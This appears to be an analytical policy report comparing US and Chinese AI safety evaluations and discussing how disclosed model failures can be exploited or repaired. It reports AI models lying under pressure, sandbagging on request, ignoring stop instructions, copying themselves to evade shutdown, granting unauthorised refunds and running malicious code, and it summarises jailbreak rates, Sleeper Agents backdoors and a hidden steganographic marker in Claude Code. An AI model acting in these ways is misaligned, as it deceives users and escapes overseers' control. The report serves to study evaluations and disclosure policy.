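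The laboratory sorts most of its results into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release a green model as usual, with continued monitoring. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and a red model requires developers to suspend development or deployment. Every model was green for hacking, and most were yellow for persuasion. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out yellow for most models.

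No model crossed a red line, but this offers limited reassurance. The laboratory acknowledges that its persuasion test, a single conversation, can't fully assess the red line for mass manipulation. It also concedes that current methods can't reliably define a red line for uncontrolled AI research.

The report's clearest safety failures are in chemistry, where it measured how often models refused harmful questions. On one list of questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 4% and OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10%, while on a second list both refused about three quarters. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 22% of the first list and 83% of the second, and DeepSeek-V3 refused 3% and 48%. All the closed American models refused more of the second list than any Chinese model did, but the first list shows that they too would often answer a dangerous question if it was asked in the right form.

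### Two persuasion tests and two rankings

In February 2026 the laboratory published an update, version 1.5. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 models, five of them American: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, and Gemma 3, a small open-weight model from Google. No single experiment covers all 13, and the summary table no longer assigns zones. Newer models have since replaced these, so the results are more useful as a guide to the methods than as a ranking of current products.

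Two of the experiments measure persuasion. In the attitude test, one model, the influencer, talks to another model that plays a voter. The voter first rates from 1 to 10 how much it agrees with a statement, for example that governments should develop nuclear energy to replace fossil fuels. Over several turns, the influencer tries to move the voter towards the other end of the scale, and the voter then rates the statement again. Any shift in the intended direction counts as a success, so moving from 3 to 4 counts as much as moving from 3 to 10.

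In the voting test, the voter has to support or oppose a ballot measure. The testers pick a side at random for the influencer to argue, and the influencer succeeds if the voter ends up on that side.

| Model | Country | Attitude test: success | Attitude test: average shift | Voting test: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 98.8% | 4.87 | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 98.8% | 5.21 | 92.7% |
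| GLM-4.7 | China | 97.1% | 3.97 | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | China | 95.5% | 3.25 | 87.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | China | 95.3% | 3.37 | 68.0% |
| Grok 4 | US | 92.2% | 3.62 | 79.2% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | China | 90.7% | 4.37 | 91.7% |
| Kimi K2 | China | 89.0% | 3.96 | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | US | 82.6% | 2.69 | 65.3% |
| Doubao 1.8 | China | 82.2% | 3.64 | 94.4% |

The two tests rank the models quite differently. Claude ties for first in the attitude test but comes seventh in the voting test, while Doubao, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, comes last in the attitude test and first in the voting test. The results show no national pattern. American models average 93% on attitudes and 79% on votes, and Chinese models average 92% and 83%.

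Liu and colleagues note that every model exceeded 50% in the voting test and conclude that the potential for manipulation is widespread, but an influencer with no effect would score roughly 50%. The voter starts with a fixed opinion and the testers choose the target side at random, so the voter already agrees with the target side about half the time. If *S* is the success rate and no voter who starts on the target side leaves it, the share of opposed voters that the influencer wins over is 2*S* − 1. That gives about 89% for Doubao, 55% for Claude and 31% for GPT-5.2, a much wider gap than in the raw success rates.

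GPT-5.2 may have scored low because it is a weak persuader, or because it held back in line with OpenAI's ban on using its products to manipulate political views. The laboratory's 2025 report mentions that ban and warns that hidden safety layers may affect results for closed models. If GPT-5.2 did hold back, its score reflects a working safeguard. The influencers were following instructions, so a high score shows a safety failure only if the developer meant its model to refuse such instructions.

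### Simulated voters and real people

The 2025 report includes the same attitude test with 8,913 human participants, so the simulated voters can be compared with real people. Claude Sonnet 4 moved 63.1% of people in the intended direction, but 93.7% of simulated voters. Across all the influencers, the average was about 51% for people and 76% for simulated voters. Shanghai AI Lab concludes that language models can't directly replace people in such tests.

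It also suggests that the two sets of results follow a similar trend, which would make simulated voters useful for ranking models even if the percentages are too high. The evidence for this is weak. Of nine models, GPT-4o was the second least persuasive with people, at 43.5%, and the second most persuasive with simulated voters, at 89.5%. The rank correlation is only about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In the 2025 tests the simulated voter was always OpenAI's o4-mini, so a high score may partly show which arguments work on that model.

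Even the human figures probably overstate persuasion. The report describes no control group that gave a second rating after an unrelated chat. People who start near one end of a scale tend to drift towards the middle when asked again, and this test would count that drift as successful persuasion. The comparison between models is more reliable, since the drift should affect them all about equally. But the laboratory set its yellow line at a 60% success rate, and with people only Claude Sonnet 4 crossed it, by three percentage points. Most models are in the yellow zone because of their results with simulated voters.

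### Hacking

The February 2026 report tests hacking with PACEbench, a set of 32 simulated targets. Some are a single server with a known flaw. Others hide flawed servers among sound ones, require the attacker to break into one machine to reach the next, or put a modern firewall in the way. A model passes a target if it succeeds in at least one of five attempts.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.335 out of 1, GPT-5.2 scored 0.280, and the best Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, scored 0.190. This agrees with CAISI's finding that the leading American models are better at hacking. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.161, behind three Chinese models, and Grok 4 came last at 0.012. No model completed the longest chain of break-ins.

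The report is inconsistent about whether any model got past a firewall. According to the text, none did, but in the results table Claude, GPT-5.2 and the Chinese MiniMax-M2.1 each succeeded against one of the three protected targets. The sentence in the text may be left over from an earlier edition, since the chapter's conclusion also refers to seven models when the table has ten. Removing the disputed successes would lower Claude's score to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to about 0.21, but they would still be the top two. For a defender, though, whether a model can get past a current firewall matters more than its rank.

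### Agents that learn bad habits

The most useful results for an American developer are probably those on agents that learn from experience. Liu and colleagues gave agents a memory of past actions and the feedback on them, then presented a new case. For example, an agent might remember that customers gave high ratings when it offered refunds, and start offering refunds that nobody had authorised. The 40 cases came from sales, customer service, medicine and finance.

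Without such memories, GPT-5.2 acted unsafely in 40% of the sales cases and in none of the others. With them, it did so in every sales and service case and half the medical ones. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 also got much worse, as did all the Chinese models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that never acted unsafely. Each field had only ten cases, so small differences mean little, but a change from none to ten out of ten is hard to attribute to chance. Nobody had told the agents to break the rules, so this is much closer to a safety failure than the persuasion results were.

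In a larger experiment with 371 cases, agents looked for software on the code-sharing site GitHub and came across projects containing malicious code. GPT-5.2 used the code in 84% of cases, Claude in 86%, Grok in 94% and Gemini in 95%. The rates for Chinese models ranged from 82% to 94%. The researchers then added a reminder that outside code might be unsafe. The rate fell to 3% for Claude and Gemini and to 21% for GPT-5.2, but only to 70% for Grok. None of the six Chinese models retested fell below 60%, and ByteDance's Seed-OSS stayed at 89%.

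The reminder's effect suggests that Claude and Gemini could already recognise the danger but didn't look for it unless prompted. Adding such a reminder would be an easy fix for their makers to try. The experiment doesn't show how much useful software the agents also rejected after the reminder, and an agent that refused all outside code would get a perfect score.

### Lying and underperforming on request

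The July 2025 report tested honesty with MASK, a benchmark published by the Center for AI Safety in the United States that distinguishes lying from being wrong. For example, a model might say, when asked neutrally, that a company recalled its phones because of faulty batteries. The tester then has the model play the company's publicist and answer a reporter. If the model now denies the recall, MASK counts the answer as a lie because it contradicts what the model appears to believe.

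In the laboratory's version, *b* is the belief a model expresses when asked neutrally and *s* is its statement under pressure. The honesty score is the share of questions on which *s* = *b*, counting only those where the model clearly took a side both times. A model that evades most questions is therefore scored only on the few that remain.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score, 93.5%, followed by o4-mini at 79.5%. GPT-4o scored 50.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.7%, close to DeepSeek's R1 at 48.0%. Gemini's neutral answers were correct 84% of the time, yet it contradicted itself on about half the questions, so knowing the facts didn't guarantee honesty. Because playing a publicist is a kind of acting, developers may disagree about whether a model should drop the role to correct the record.

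The same report describes a test of sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms. The researchers gave each model 200 general-knowledge questions and told it to aim for a particular score, such as 25%. For targets below its normal score, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed by 13 points on average and Claude Sonnet 4 by 46. The laboratory considers a smaller miss more dangerous because it shows that the model can control how capable it looks.

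That is a reasonable warning about ability, but the models were doing what the tester asked. This experiment can't detect the worrying case, in which a model decides by itself to fail a safety test and hides the decision. Claude Sonnet 4's large misses may not show restraint, since it may just have been bad at hitting a target.

### Can a model copy itself?

Chinese research on self-replication goes back to December 2024, when Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that an agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 had produced a running copy of itself in half of their trials. One built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 did so in 90%. The researchers called this crossing a red line. But they had instructed the agents to replicate, on a machine that already held the model's files and presented few obstacles. Copying files and starting a program is ordinary work for a software agent, so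 the trials showed that the agents could replicate but gave no evidence that they would try to escape without being told to. In 2025 the Fudan group reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves.

Shanghai AI Lab designed its test partly to avoid this weakness and never asked the agent to copy itself. In the version described in the February 2026 report, the agent learns that it is a service running on a cluster of computers and that its job is to stay available. Another process keeps shutting down its instances. The agent can start more instances in the same place, where the process will shut them down again, or set up a separate deployment that the process doesn't touch.

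This test used older models than the report's other experiments. Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash started new instances in every trial, and GPT-4o did in 90%. Setting up a separate deployment was much less common: Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 70% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 40%, GPT-4o and Gemini in 20%, and o4-mini never. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 50%. The laboratory had used ten trials per model in 2025. If it did so again here, the difference between 70% and 40% could easily be due to chance.

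The agents had instructions to take "appropriate measures" to keep the service running, which strongly encouraged them to start another instance, as a human engineer would. The report labels the separate deployment "task completion", so it counts the same act as both a success and a danger. Creating too many instances is better evidence of a safety failure. Claude Sonnet 4 exceeded three instances in 90% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 80%, which would waste a company's computing resources even if nothing had escaped.

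The results for closed models have a more basic problem. The laboratory defines self-replication as copying a model's weights along with its software, but according to its 2025 description of the equipment, it reached closed models through outside APIs. An agent built on Claude could therefore copy only the program that sends questions to Claude. The weights stayed on the provider's servers, and Anthropic could have disabled every copy by closing the account.

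### A Beijing ranking with Claude on top

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares 22 American and Chinese models on 94 kinds of risk. Most of the team work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Anthropic's Claude models rank safest overall, with the DeepSeek and GPT families next to or close behind them.

The jailbreak results vary more within each country than between the two. With five publicly known jailbreaks, the average attack success rate on ordinary harmful requests was 0.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but 33% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Among the Chinese models, it was 0.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 45% for a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 specialised for long reasoning. The rate for Gemini 3 Flash was only 1.7%, so Google had greatly improved its defence against these particular attacks.

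The most alarming result for OpenAI and Google came from a test of whether models stop when told to. The researchers gave models long tasks with a strong incentive to finish, then told them to stop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to comply in 2% of cases, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro failed in 100%. A 100% failure rate could mean that the models have a serious flaw or that the set-up didn't suit them. The same column lists 0.09% for Kimi K2.5 and 0.11% for Qwen3-Max, although nearly all the other entries are whole numbers. These look like 9% and 11% entered as fractions, so the table needs checking. OpenAI can check it because the benchmark is public, unlike CAISI's private hijacking test.

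Claude did badly in another test, which used 3,403 written scenarios about robots. Claude Haiku 4.5 went along with unsafe instructions 69% of the time, the worst result, while GPT-5.2 did so 9% of the time, the best. An overall ranking doesn't show this kind of reversal, and a company choosing a model to control a warehouse robot would want to rank the two in the opposite order.

The benchmark also tests whether models will sandbag for commercial reasons. A standing instruction tells the model to give worse answers to a user on a free plan, to encourage an upgrade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never complied, GPT-5.2 did in 35% of cases, and Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max each did in 70%. A model that complies is again following an instruction, but this one disadvantages a user who doesn't know about it.

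Some of the other scores are hard to interpret. The researchers counted Claude Haiku 4.5 as failing 25% of the time when they asked harmful science questions directly, but only 1.6% of the time when they wrapped such questions in a jailbreak. The model had probably learned to recognise the jailbreaks, and some of the direct questions may have looked like legitimate science. The catastrophic-risk tests, including one on self-replication, are written questions about imagined situations. The researchers counted GPT-4o's answers as unsafe on every self-replication question and GPT-5.2's on 13%, but neither model had access to a computer where it could try to copy itself.

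### Borrowed tests and judges

Both Chinese teams build on existing methods, including MASK. The Shanghai laboratory also takes hacking exercises from CyBench, which CAISI uses too, and ballot measures from a collection of tests that OpenAI published. It runs some of its tests of general ability on software from UK AISI. These shared methods make the results easier for Americans to check and harder to dismiss as propaganda, but they also mean that agreement between the two sides is not always independent confirmation. Likewise, the Shanghai and Beijing teams both found Claude models unusually honest, but both relied on MASK and would share any mistake in it.

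The judges were also American models. Tong and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o, which was one of the models they tested, to decide whether an answer was unsafe. Liu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the agents with memories, including one built on Gemini 3 Pro. A model may underrate the risk in answers that resemble its own, and having people grade a sample would show how much this affects the results.

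Another weakness is that neither report establishes whether testers accessed the closed American models through official services or through the unreliable resellers that many researchers in China use. In a separate experiment on agents that rewrite their own instructions, the Shanghai team left out the leading closed models, citing "practical constraints".

Concordia AI, which describes itself as an independent social enterprise, worked with the Shanghai laboratory on the framework behind the laboratory's reports. It also monitors the risks of models from several countries and has ties to developers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has authors from both Concordia and Z.ai, whose GLM-4.7 is one of the models in the Shanghai comparison. Working with a developer can help an evaluator get a failure repaired, but it also gives outsiders a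 reason to ask for the data behind any ranking in which that developer does well.

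## How can a finding be exploited instead of repaired?

The Shanghai laboratory found that agents built on GPT-5.2 usually accepted malicious code from GitHub. OpenAI can learn from this result what to repair, but a criminal can also learn that GitHub is a good place to leave malicious code. Most safety findings have both uses. How much a finding helps each side depends on which details the tester shares, with whom, and how long before the repair.

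### The parts of a finding

A complete finding has five parts, and a tester can release some of them and withhold the rest.

| Part of the finding | Who can use it to reduce harm | Who can use it for an attack or an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| That a failure exists | Buyers choosing a product; the maker, who can start looking | The rival's sales staff and government; attackers, who learn that a search is worthwhile |
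| How often it occurs | The maker, deciding what to repair first | Attackers, estimating how many attempts they need |
| How to trigger it | The maker, who has to reproduce the failure and test the repair | Attackers, immediately |
| What causes it | Any developer who trains models in a similar way | Attackers looking for related failures |
| How to repair it | Any developer with the same problem | The maker as a competitor, which saves the cost of the research |

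The trigger is the hardest part of a finding to share safely, because a developer needs the same information to fix the failure that an attacker needs to exploit it. CAISI's secrecy about its hijacking test keeps the attacks from spreading, but it leaves developers little to work with unless CAISI sends them the test items privately.

Withholding the trigger protects users less when triggers are easy to find. Automated jailbreak searches like Cisco's cost very little, so anyone who reads that such searches nearly always succeed on a model can run one. A trigger that appears only after an agent has taken many steps is harder to guess, so withholding it protects users for longer.

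Knowing a failure's cause and how to repair it helps builders more than attackers, so a company that shares this knowledge helps its competitors. If an American company worked out why certain political words made R1 write insecure code and told DeepSeek, DeepSeek would get a better product without paying for the research. The American company would have to decide whether safer code for R1's users justified giving DeepSeek that advantage.

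### Copies that nobody can patch

When a developer repairs a model that runs on its own servers, it can switch all its users to the repaired version. Ordinary software is slower to repair because customers have to install the update. Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding* (2026) reports that 38% of critical exposures from its monthly updates stay open for more than five days, while an attacker can turn a flaw into a working exploit within hours.

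Released weights are even harder to repair. The developer can publish a repaired version, but it can't recall or remotely alter the copies people have already downloaded, and it usually doesn't know who has them. Some users will also keep the old version because they have built a product on it and the new one behaves differently in other ways.

The harm from exploiting a finding depends on the kind of failure. Someone who jailbreaks a model they have downloaded will never install the repair. But they can also remove the model's refusals altogether, so a newly published jailbreak adds little to what they can already do.

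In agent hijacking, the person running the model is the victim. They would want the repair but may never hear of it, and a published trigger will work on their agent until they install the repair. Testers therefore have more reason to withhold a hijacking trigger than a jailbreak for the same open-weight model. Users can limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do, but only if someone tells them about the problem.

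### Attacking before the repair

The software industry's standard answer to this problem is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker of a flawed product first and publishing after it has had time to repair the flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures*, the usual period is 90 days, but some people in the industry now consider that far too long because AI tools find flaws so quickly.

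During that period, a small group knows about a flaw that everyone else is still exposed to. The group can include more than the finder and the maker. Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives security companies early details of flaws so that they can protect their customers sooner. It included at least a dozen Chinese companies, which used to get the details at least 24 hours before the public.

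In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. They breached more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). Microsoft blamed hackers working for the Chinese state for at least some of the attacks, and Beijing denied involvement.

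Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that Microsoft notified the programme's members of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July. Some experts concluded that a member had probably leaked the details. The dates are consistent with a leak, but also with attackers finding the flaws independently, and a Microsoft spokesman said there were "multiple working theories". The programme's history makes a leak more plausible. In 2012 Microsoft accused a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPtech, of breaking its non-disclosure agreement, and in 2021 it suspected at least two others of leaking flaws in its Exchange email software before a worldwide hacking campaign.

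Microsoft then stopped sharing "proof of concept" code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw, with members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. These members now get a general written description instead, at the same time as Microsoft releases the repair.

Defenders use demonstration code to test their protections quickly. The change therefore takes away a head start that customers of the affected Chinese firms had on all attackers, including criminals with no connection to Beijing. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, still called it a "fantastic change", because the Chinese members have to respond to incentives from their government.

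### Stockpiling

A government can also keep a finding for later use. In China, the incentive to do this comes partly from rules that three agencies issued in July 2021. In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) explain that the rules require companies doing business in China to report software flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. The ministry passes the reports to the national cyber incident response centre, whose partners include a known military contractor and a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

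The rules forbid researchers to exaggerate a flaw's severity or publish demonstration code, and they restrict publication before a repair is ready. These restrictions resemble good practice elsewhere. The danger is that a state with its own hacking units learns of the flaw while users are still exposed.

The Ministry of State Security also receives flaws more directly. Cary and Del Rosso found that 151 companies provide them to a database the ministry runs, at a rate of at least 1,955 a year, including at least 141 critical ones. They believe the ministry almost certainly evaluates these flaws for offensive use. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, goes further in *China’s Cyber Capabilities* (2022), stating that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government.

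The added effect of the 2021 rules is less clear. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese hacking groups were using a larger number of previously unknown flaws and called this a "likely" result of the rules. Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data doesn't establish a trend.

The best-known case under the new regime concerned Log4j, a free logging program built into a vast number of other products. By some estimates, a flaw in it left a tenth of the world's digital systems vulnerable. Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, found the flaw and reported it privately on 24 November 2021 to the Apache Software Foundation, the US-based organisation that maintains Log4j. By 9 December he had also warned Apache that people were discussing the flaw online.

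Later that month, the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership that shares information about cyber threats. According to the South China Morning Post, Alibaba Cloud said that its engineer had followed "industry norms" but that the company had not realised how severe the flaw was and had not told the government in time. *Dragon Tails* (Scott, Bracket and colleagues, 2022) notes that the ministry may have based the suspension on its contract with the company rather than on the new rules. Either way, other Chinese companies could see that Alibaba Cloud had properly reported the flaw to the software's foreign maker and that its own government had punished it for not also reporting promptly at home.

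Scott and colleagues examined whether Chinese researchers reported fewer flaws to foreign makers after that, using records from Microsoft, the software company Red Hat and several open-source projects. They found that national rules affect the supply of reports in some circumstances, but less strongly and consistently than they had expected. American policy also had an effect. Reports from certain foreign firms fell significantly after the United States put them on its trade blacklist, according to Cary and Del Rosso's summary of the same study.

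The Chinese rules don't forbid telling a foreign maker about a flaw in its product. The law firm Garrigues lists a duty to immediately notify the supplier of a flawed component, and that supplier may well be foreign. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, however, describes the rules as prohibiting disclosure to foreign entities.

It is unclear whether a jailbreak or other failure in an AI model's behaviour counts as a flaw under rules written for "network products". If it does, and UK AISI showed a Chinese developer how the developer's agents could be hijacked, the developer would have to inform the ministry within 48 hours, long before it could retrain the model. A foreign tester who gives a trigger to a Chinese developer should assume the Chinese government may receive it too.

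The United States has no such general duty to report, so researchers can tell the maker alone. But American agencies also find and buy flaws. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, officials from intelligence, military, law-enforcement and civilian departments decide whether to tell the maker or keep a flaw secret for the government's own operations. They consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it would be for intelligence. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, though outsiders can't check individual decisions.

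Some American experts want the United States to keep more flaws secret. Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, describes an Atlantic Council report arguing that the country must strengthen its own supply of exploits to stay competitive. A Chinese laboratory that found a way to hijack an American coding agent would therefore have its own reasons to worry about who else might receive the details.

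AI findings differ from software flaws in how long they stay useful. A secret way to hijack a hosted model may stop working at the next update, even if the developer never noticed the flaw. A similar method works on an open-weight model for as long as people run that version, so it is more useful to stockpile.

### The Claude Code case

In the summer of 2026, a true discovery about an American AI product became a political weapon within about a week. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs on a user's own computer and can read files and execute commands. Around the end of June, users found that it contained hidden code for identifying people with links to China. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, with the discovery. *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, by the web developer Thereallo (2026),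 analyzes the code in detail.

The code ran only when someone had set the tool to send its requests through a server other than Anthropic's own, as customers of resellers do. It then checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone, whether the server's address was on a list of Chinese companies and resellers, and whether that address contained the name of a Chinese AI developer. It recorded the answers by slightly changing the punctuation of a sentence that gave the model the date, a form of steganography, which means hiding information in something innocuous. The three yes-or-no answers produced eight possible versions of the sentence, which looked almost identical to a human reader but which Anthropic's computers could easily tell apart.

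The check had been in the product since version 2.1.91, released on 2 April, and the release notes didn't mention it. Anthropic had also disguised the list of addresses so that a simple search of the program wouldn't reveal it.

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed the discovery on X. He said the code was an experiment that began in March to prevent abuse by unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation. He added that the team had since built stronger protections and would remove the code in the next day's release.

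This explanation fits what the code looked for. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* had already argued that Chinese laboratories reach Claude through commercial resellers, and in June the company had accused Alibaba of the largest such operation yet. The secrecy also makes sense, since a reseller who knew about the check could avoid it. Thereallo didn't consider the feature malicious but thought Anthropic should have documented it. He expected a determined adversary to get past it, so it would mostly catch ordinary developers with unusual set-ups. He lists research projects among those that might use such a server. A safety researcher in China who used Claude Code through a reseller could have carried the same mark as someone copying the model.

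Alibaba reacted first, telling employees in an internal notice on 3 July that it would ban Claude Code from 10 July because of "back-door risks" (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba bans Claude Code over hidden Chinese user tracking*). On 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database, which the industry ministry runs, warned of a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without their consent (CBS News, *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*). It told users of versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 to uninstall them or upgrade to a version without the code. Anthropic replied that users in China were never supposed to have the product (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*). Its terms of service did exclude them, but the reply didn't explain why Anthropic had hidden the code.

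Much of the Chinese complaint was accurate. Anthropic had put concealed code into a tool with broad access to people's computers, and the code sent information about them without telling them. The word "backdoor" is harder to defend, because it normally means a hidden way into a system, and nobody has shown that this code let Anthropic read files or run commands. The marker itself contained no name or account number, although Thereallo's analysis shows that the surrounding text could include the user's email address in plain text.

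The most careful Chinese assessment, the security company Antiy's *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, grades each claim by the strength of its evidence. It treats the hidden marking as well supported, finds insufficient evidence of spyware or stolen code, and concludes that outsiders can't verify what Anthropic's servers did with the marker. Antiy still prefers the term "backdoor risk". Anthropic could have settled some of these questions by publishing a detailed account of the feature, but it had not done so by 7 July, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026).

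Antiy also turned Anthropic's safety research against the company. For *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Antiy concedes that this doesn't show that Claude has such a trigger, but calls the technical logic of the paper and the hidden marker "completely consistent". That goes too far, because the experimental model changed its behaviour in response to the date, while nobody has shown that Claude behaved differently for marked users. A company that expects its research to be used this way may hesitate to publish unwelcome results.

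A commentary in the state-run newspaper Global Times made the broadest use of the case. It called Claude Code the "Trojan horse" of the AI era, argued that China could be secure only with its own hardware and software, and praised Chinese open models as a cheaper alternative. None of these claims follows from a hidden marker in one American program. An open model is easier to inspect, but the program around it could contain a similar check.

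Alibaba's motives are more mixed. Its ban took effect after Anthropic had promised to remove the code, and the national database listed an upgrade as a sufficient fix. A company might reasonably distrust a supplier that had once hidden something. But *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) reports that, according to a source who spoke to Reuters, Alibaba also faced legal risks if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms of service. The ban removed that risk and gave Alibaba a public grievance against its accuser.

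Anthropic had intended the check, so it was a policy and not a safety failure. Independent users, not a rival laboratory, published everything they knew about it, which led Anthropic to promise to remove it. The Chinese government issued its warning about a week later. The warning was still useful to people running old versions, but it would have been politically useful whether or not anything remained to repair.

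### Learning a rival's weaknesses through talks

Safety talks between governments can expose weaknesses even when neither side reveals what triggers a failure. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argued in July that such talks would serve US security by giving Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, said that talks could show Americans China's "successes and failures". She argued that refusing to talk would prevent the United States from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

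Chu's case for dialogue may well persuade Americans who regard talks as a concession. But Chinese officials can read it too, and it gives them a reason to send delegates who know little or say little. Delegates from both countries risk giving away information, even through their questions. If one side keeps asking how to detect sandbagging, the other may infer that the first side's tests don't detect it well. Joint research could reveal more, because the participants would see each other's methods.

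Microsoft once accepted a similar risk to reassure Beijing. From at least 2003 it let the Chinese government examine its source code, and it later set up "transparency centers" in China where officials could check for backdoors. Someone checking source code for deliberate backdoors can also notice accidental flaws. According to Claims Journal, Microsoft confirmed in 2025 that it had long since closed the centers and that nobody had visited one in China since 2019. Microsoft didn't say that inspectors had misused what they saw.

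### When does telling a rival pay?

The considerations so far can be put into a simple rule. It is illustrative, and no government is known to use it. Suppose a country finds a failure in a rival's model and has to choose between telling the maker and keeping the finding secret. Telling pays when

*r* × *s* > (1 − *q*) × *v* + *b*

Here *s* is the spillover harm, which the failure in the rival's system would do in the finder's own country, and *r* is the share of that harm that telling the rival would prevent. The value of the secret, for example to an intelligence agency, is *v*, and *b* is the competitive gain to the rival from receiving the finding. The chance that others will find the flaw anyway is *q*. The rule multiplies *v* by 1 − *q* because the finder loses little by giving up a secret that others would soon discover.

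If *s* = 100, *r* = 0.3, *v* = 40 and *b* = 5, telling prevents 30 units of harm. When *q* is 0.5, telling also causes a loss of 0.5 × 40 + 5 = 25, so it is better than secrecy. When *q* is 0.2, the loss rises to 0.8 × 40 + 5 = 37, and secrecy is better. The loss equals the harm prevented when *q* is 0.375.

Therefore, *q* is often the hardest number to estimate. For a jailbreak that an automated search can find for a few dollars, it must be close to 1, so secrecy gains almost nothing. It would be lower for a flaw like the effect of political words on the code R1 writes, which CrowdStrike needed a large experiment to find. As AI systems get better at finding flaws, *q* should rise for most findings, which strengthens the case for sharing them.

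Released weights reduce *r* because many users will never install the repair. If *r* falls to 0.2 in the example, telling prevents harm worth only 20 and is no longer worthwhile even at *q* = 0.5. But the secret keeps some of its value after disclosure because the flaw can still be exploited on old copies. If telling destroys only 25 of the 40 units of value, the loss from telling falls to 0.5 × 25 + 5 = 17.5, and telling is worthwhile again.

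The rule leaves out the possibility that whoever finds the flaw independently will report it to the maker instead of attacking with it. The repair would then have happened anyway, so *r* should count only the extra harm that telling prevents. The rule also leaves out the risk created by a duty to inform the state within 48 hours, since the rival's intelligence service might use the trigger against other people before the maker repairs the flaw.

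The answer also depends on who is deciding. An intelligence agency gains *v* but bears little of the spillover harm *s*, which falls on hospitals, companies and ordinary users. This is a good reason to give civilian departments a say, as the American process does. For a private laboratory with no use for the secret, *v* is zero, and in the example the country gains, by 30 to 5, if the laboratory tells. But the laboratory bears only a small part of the spillover harm, while its rival's competitive gain may come largely at the laboratory's expense. The laboratory could therefore stay silent when its own country would be better off if it told.

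## What makes a developer act on a rival's criticism?

Telling a rival about a failure prevents harm only if the rival then does something about it. Seven conditions might make that more likely:

- The developer can reproduce the failure.
- The critic runs the same test on its own side's models.
- The developer hears about the failure before the public does.
- The developer has a channel for receiving reports.
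- The developer is able to repair the fault.
- Ignoring the report would cost the developer something.
- The critic decides what it publishes.

The evidence on all seven is thin because few cases are public and developers rarely explain why they changed a model. The clearest cases of repair came after someone showed a developer one specific defect in a product that the developer could update on its own.

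### Two American rivals test each other

The best-documented case of rivals testing each other involves OpenAI and Anthropic. They are commercial rivals under the same government and courts, so the case is weak evidence about how a Chinese developer would treat an American report.

In early summer 2025, each company ran its in-house safety tests on the other's public models through the API. Each also relaxed some of the filters around its own models so that the filters wouldn't interfere with the tests. The companies exchanged results to catch misunderstandings before both published on 27 August.

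*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and ran the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the most laborious test, a version of Claude played the user and invented the surrounding situation. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. Another copy of Claude graded the conversations, nearly always without being told which model it was grading.

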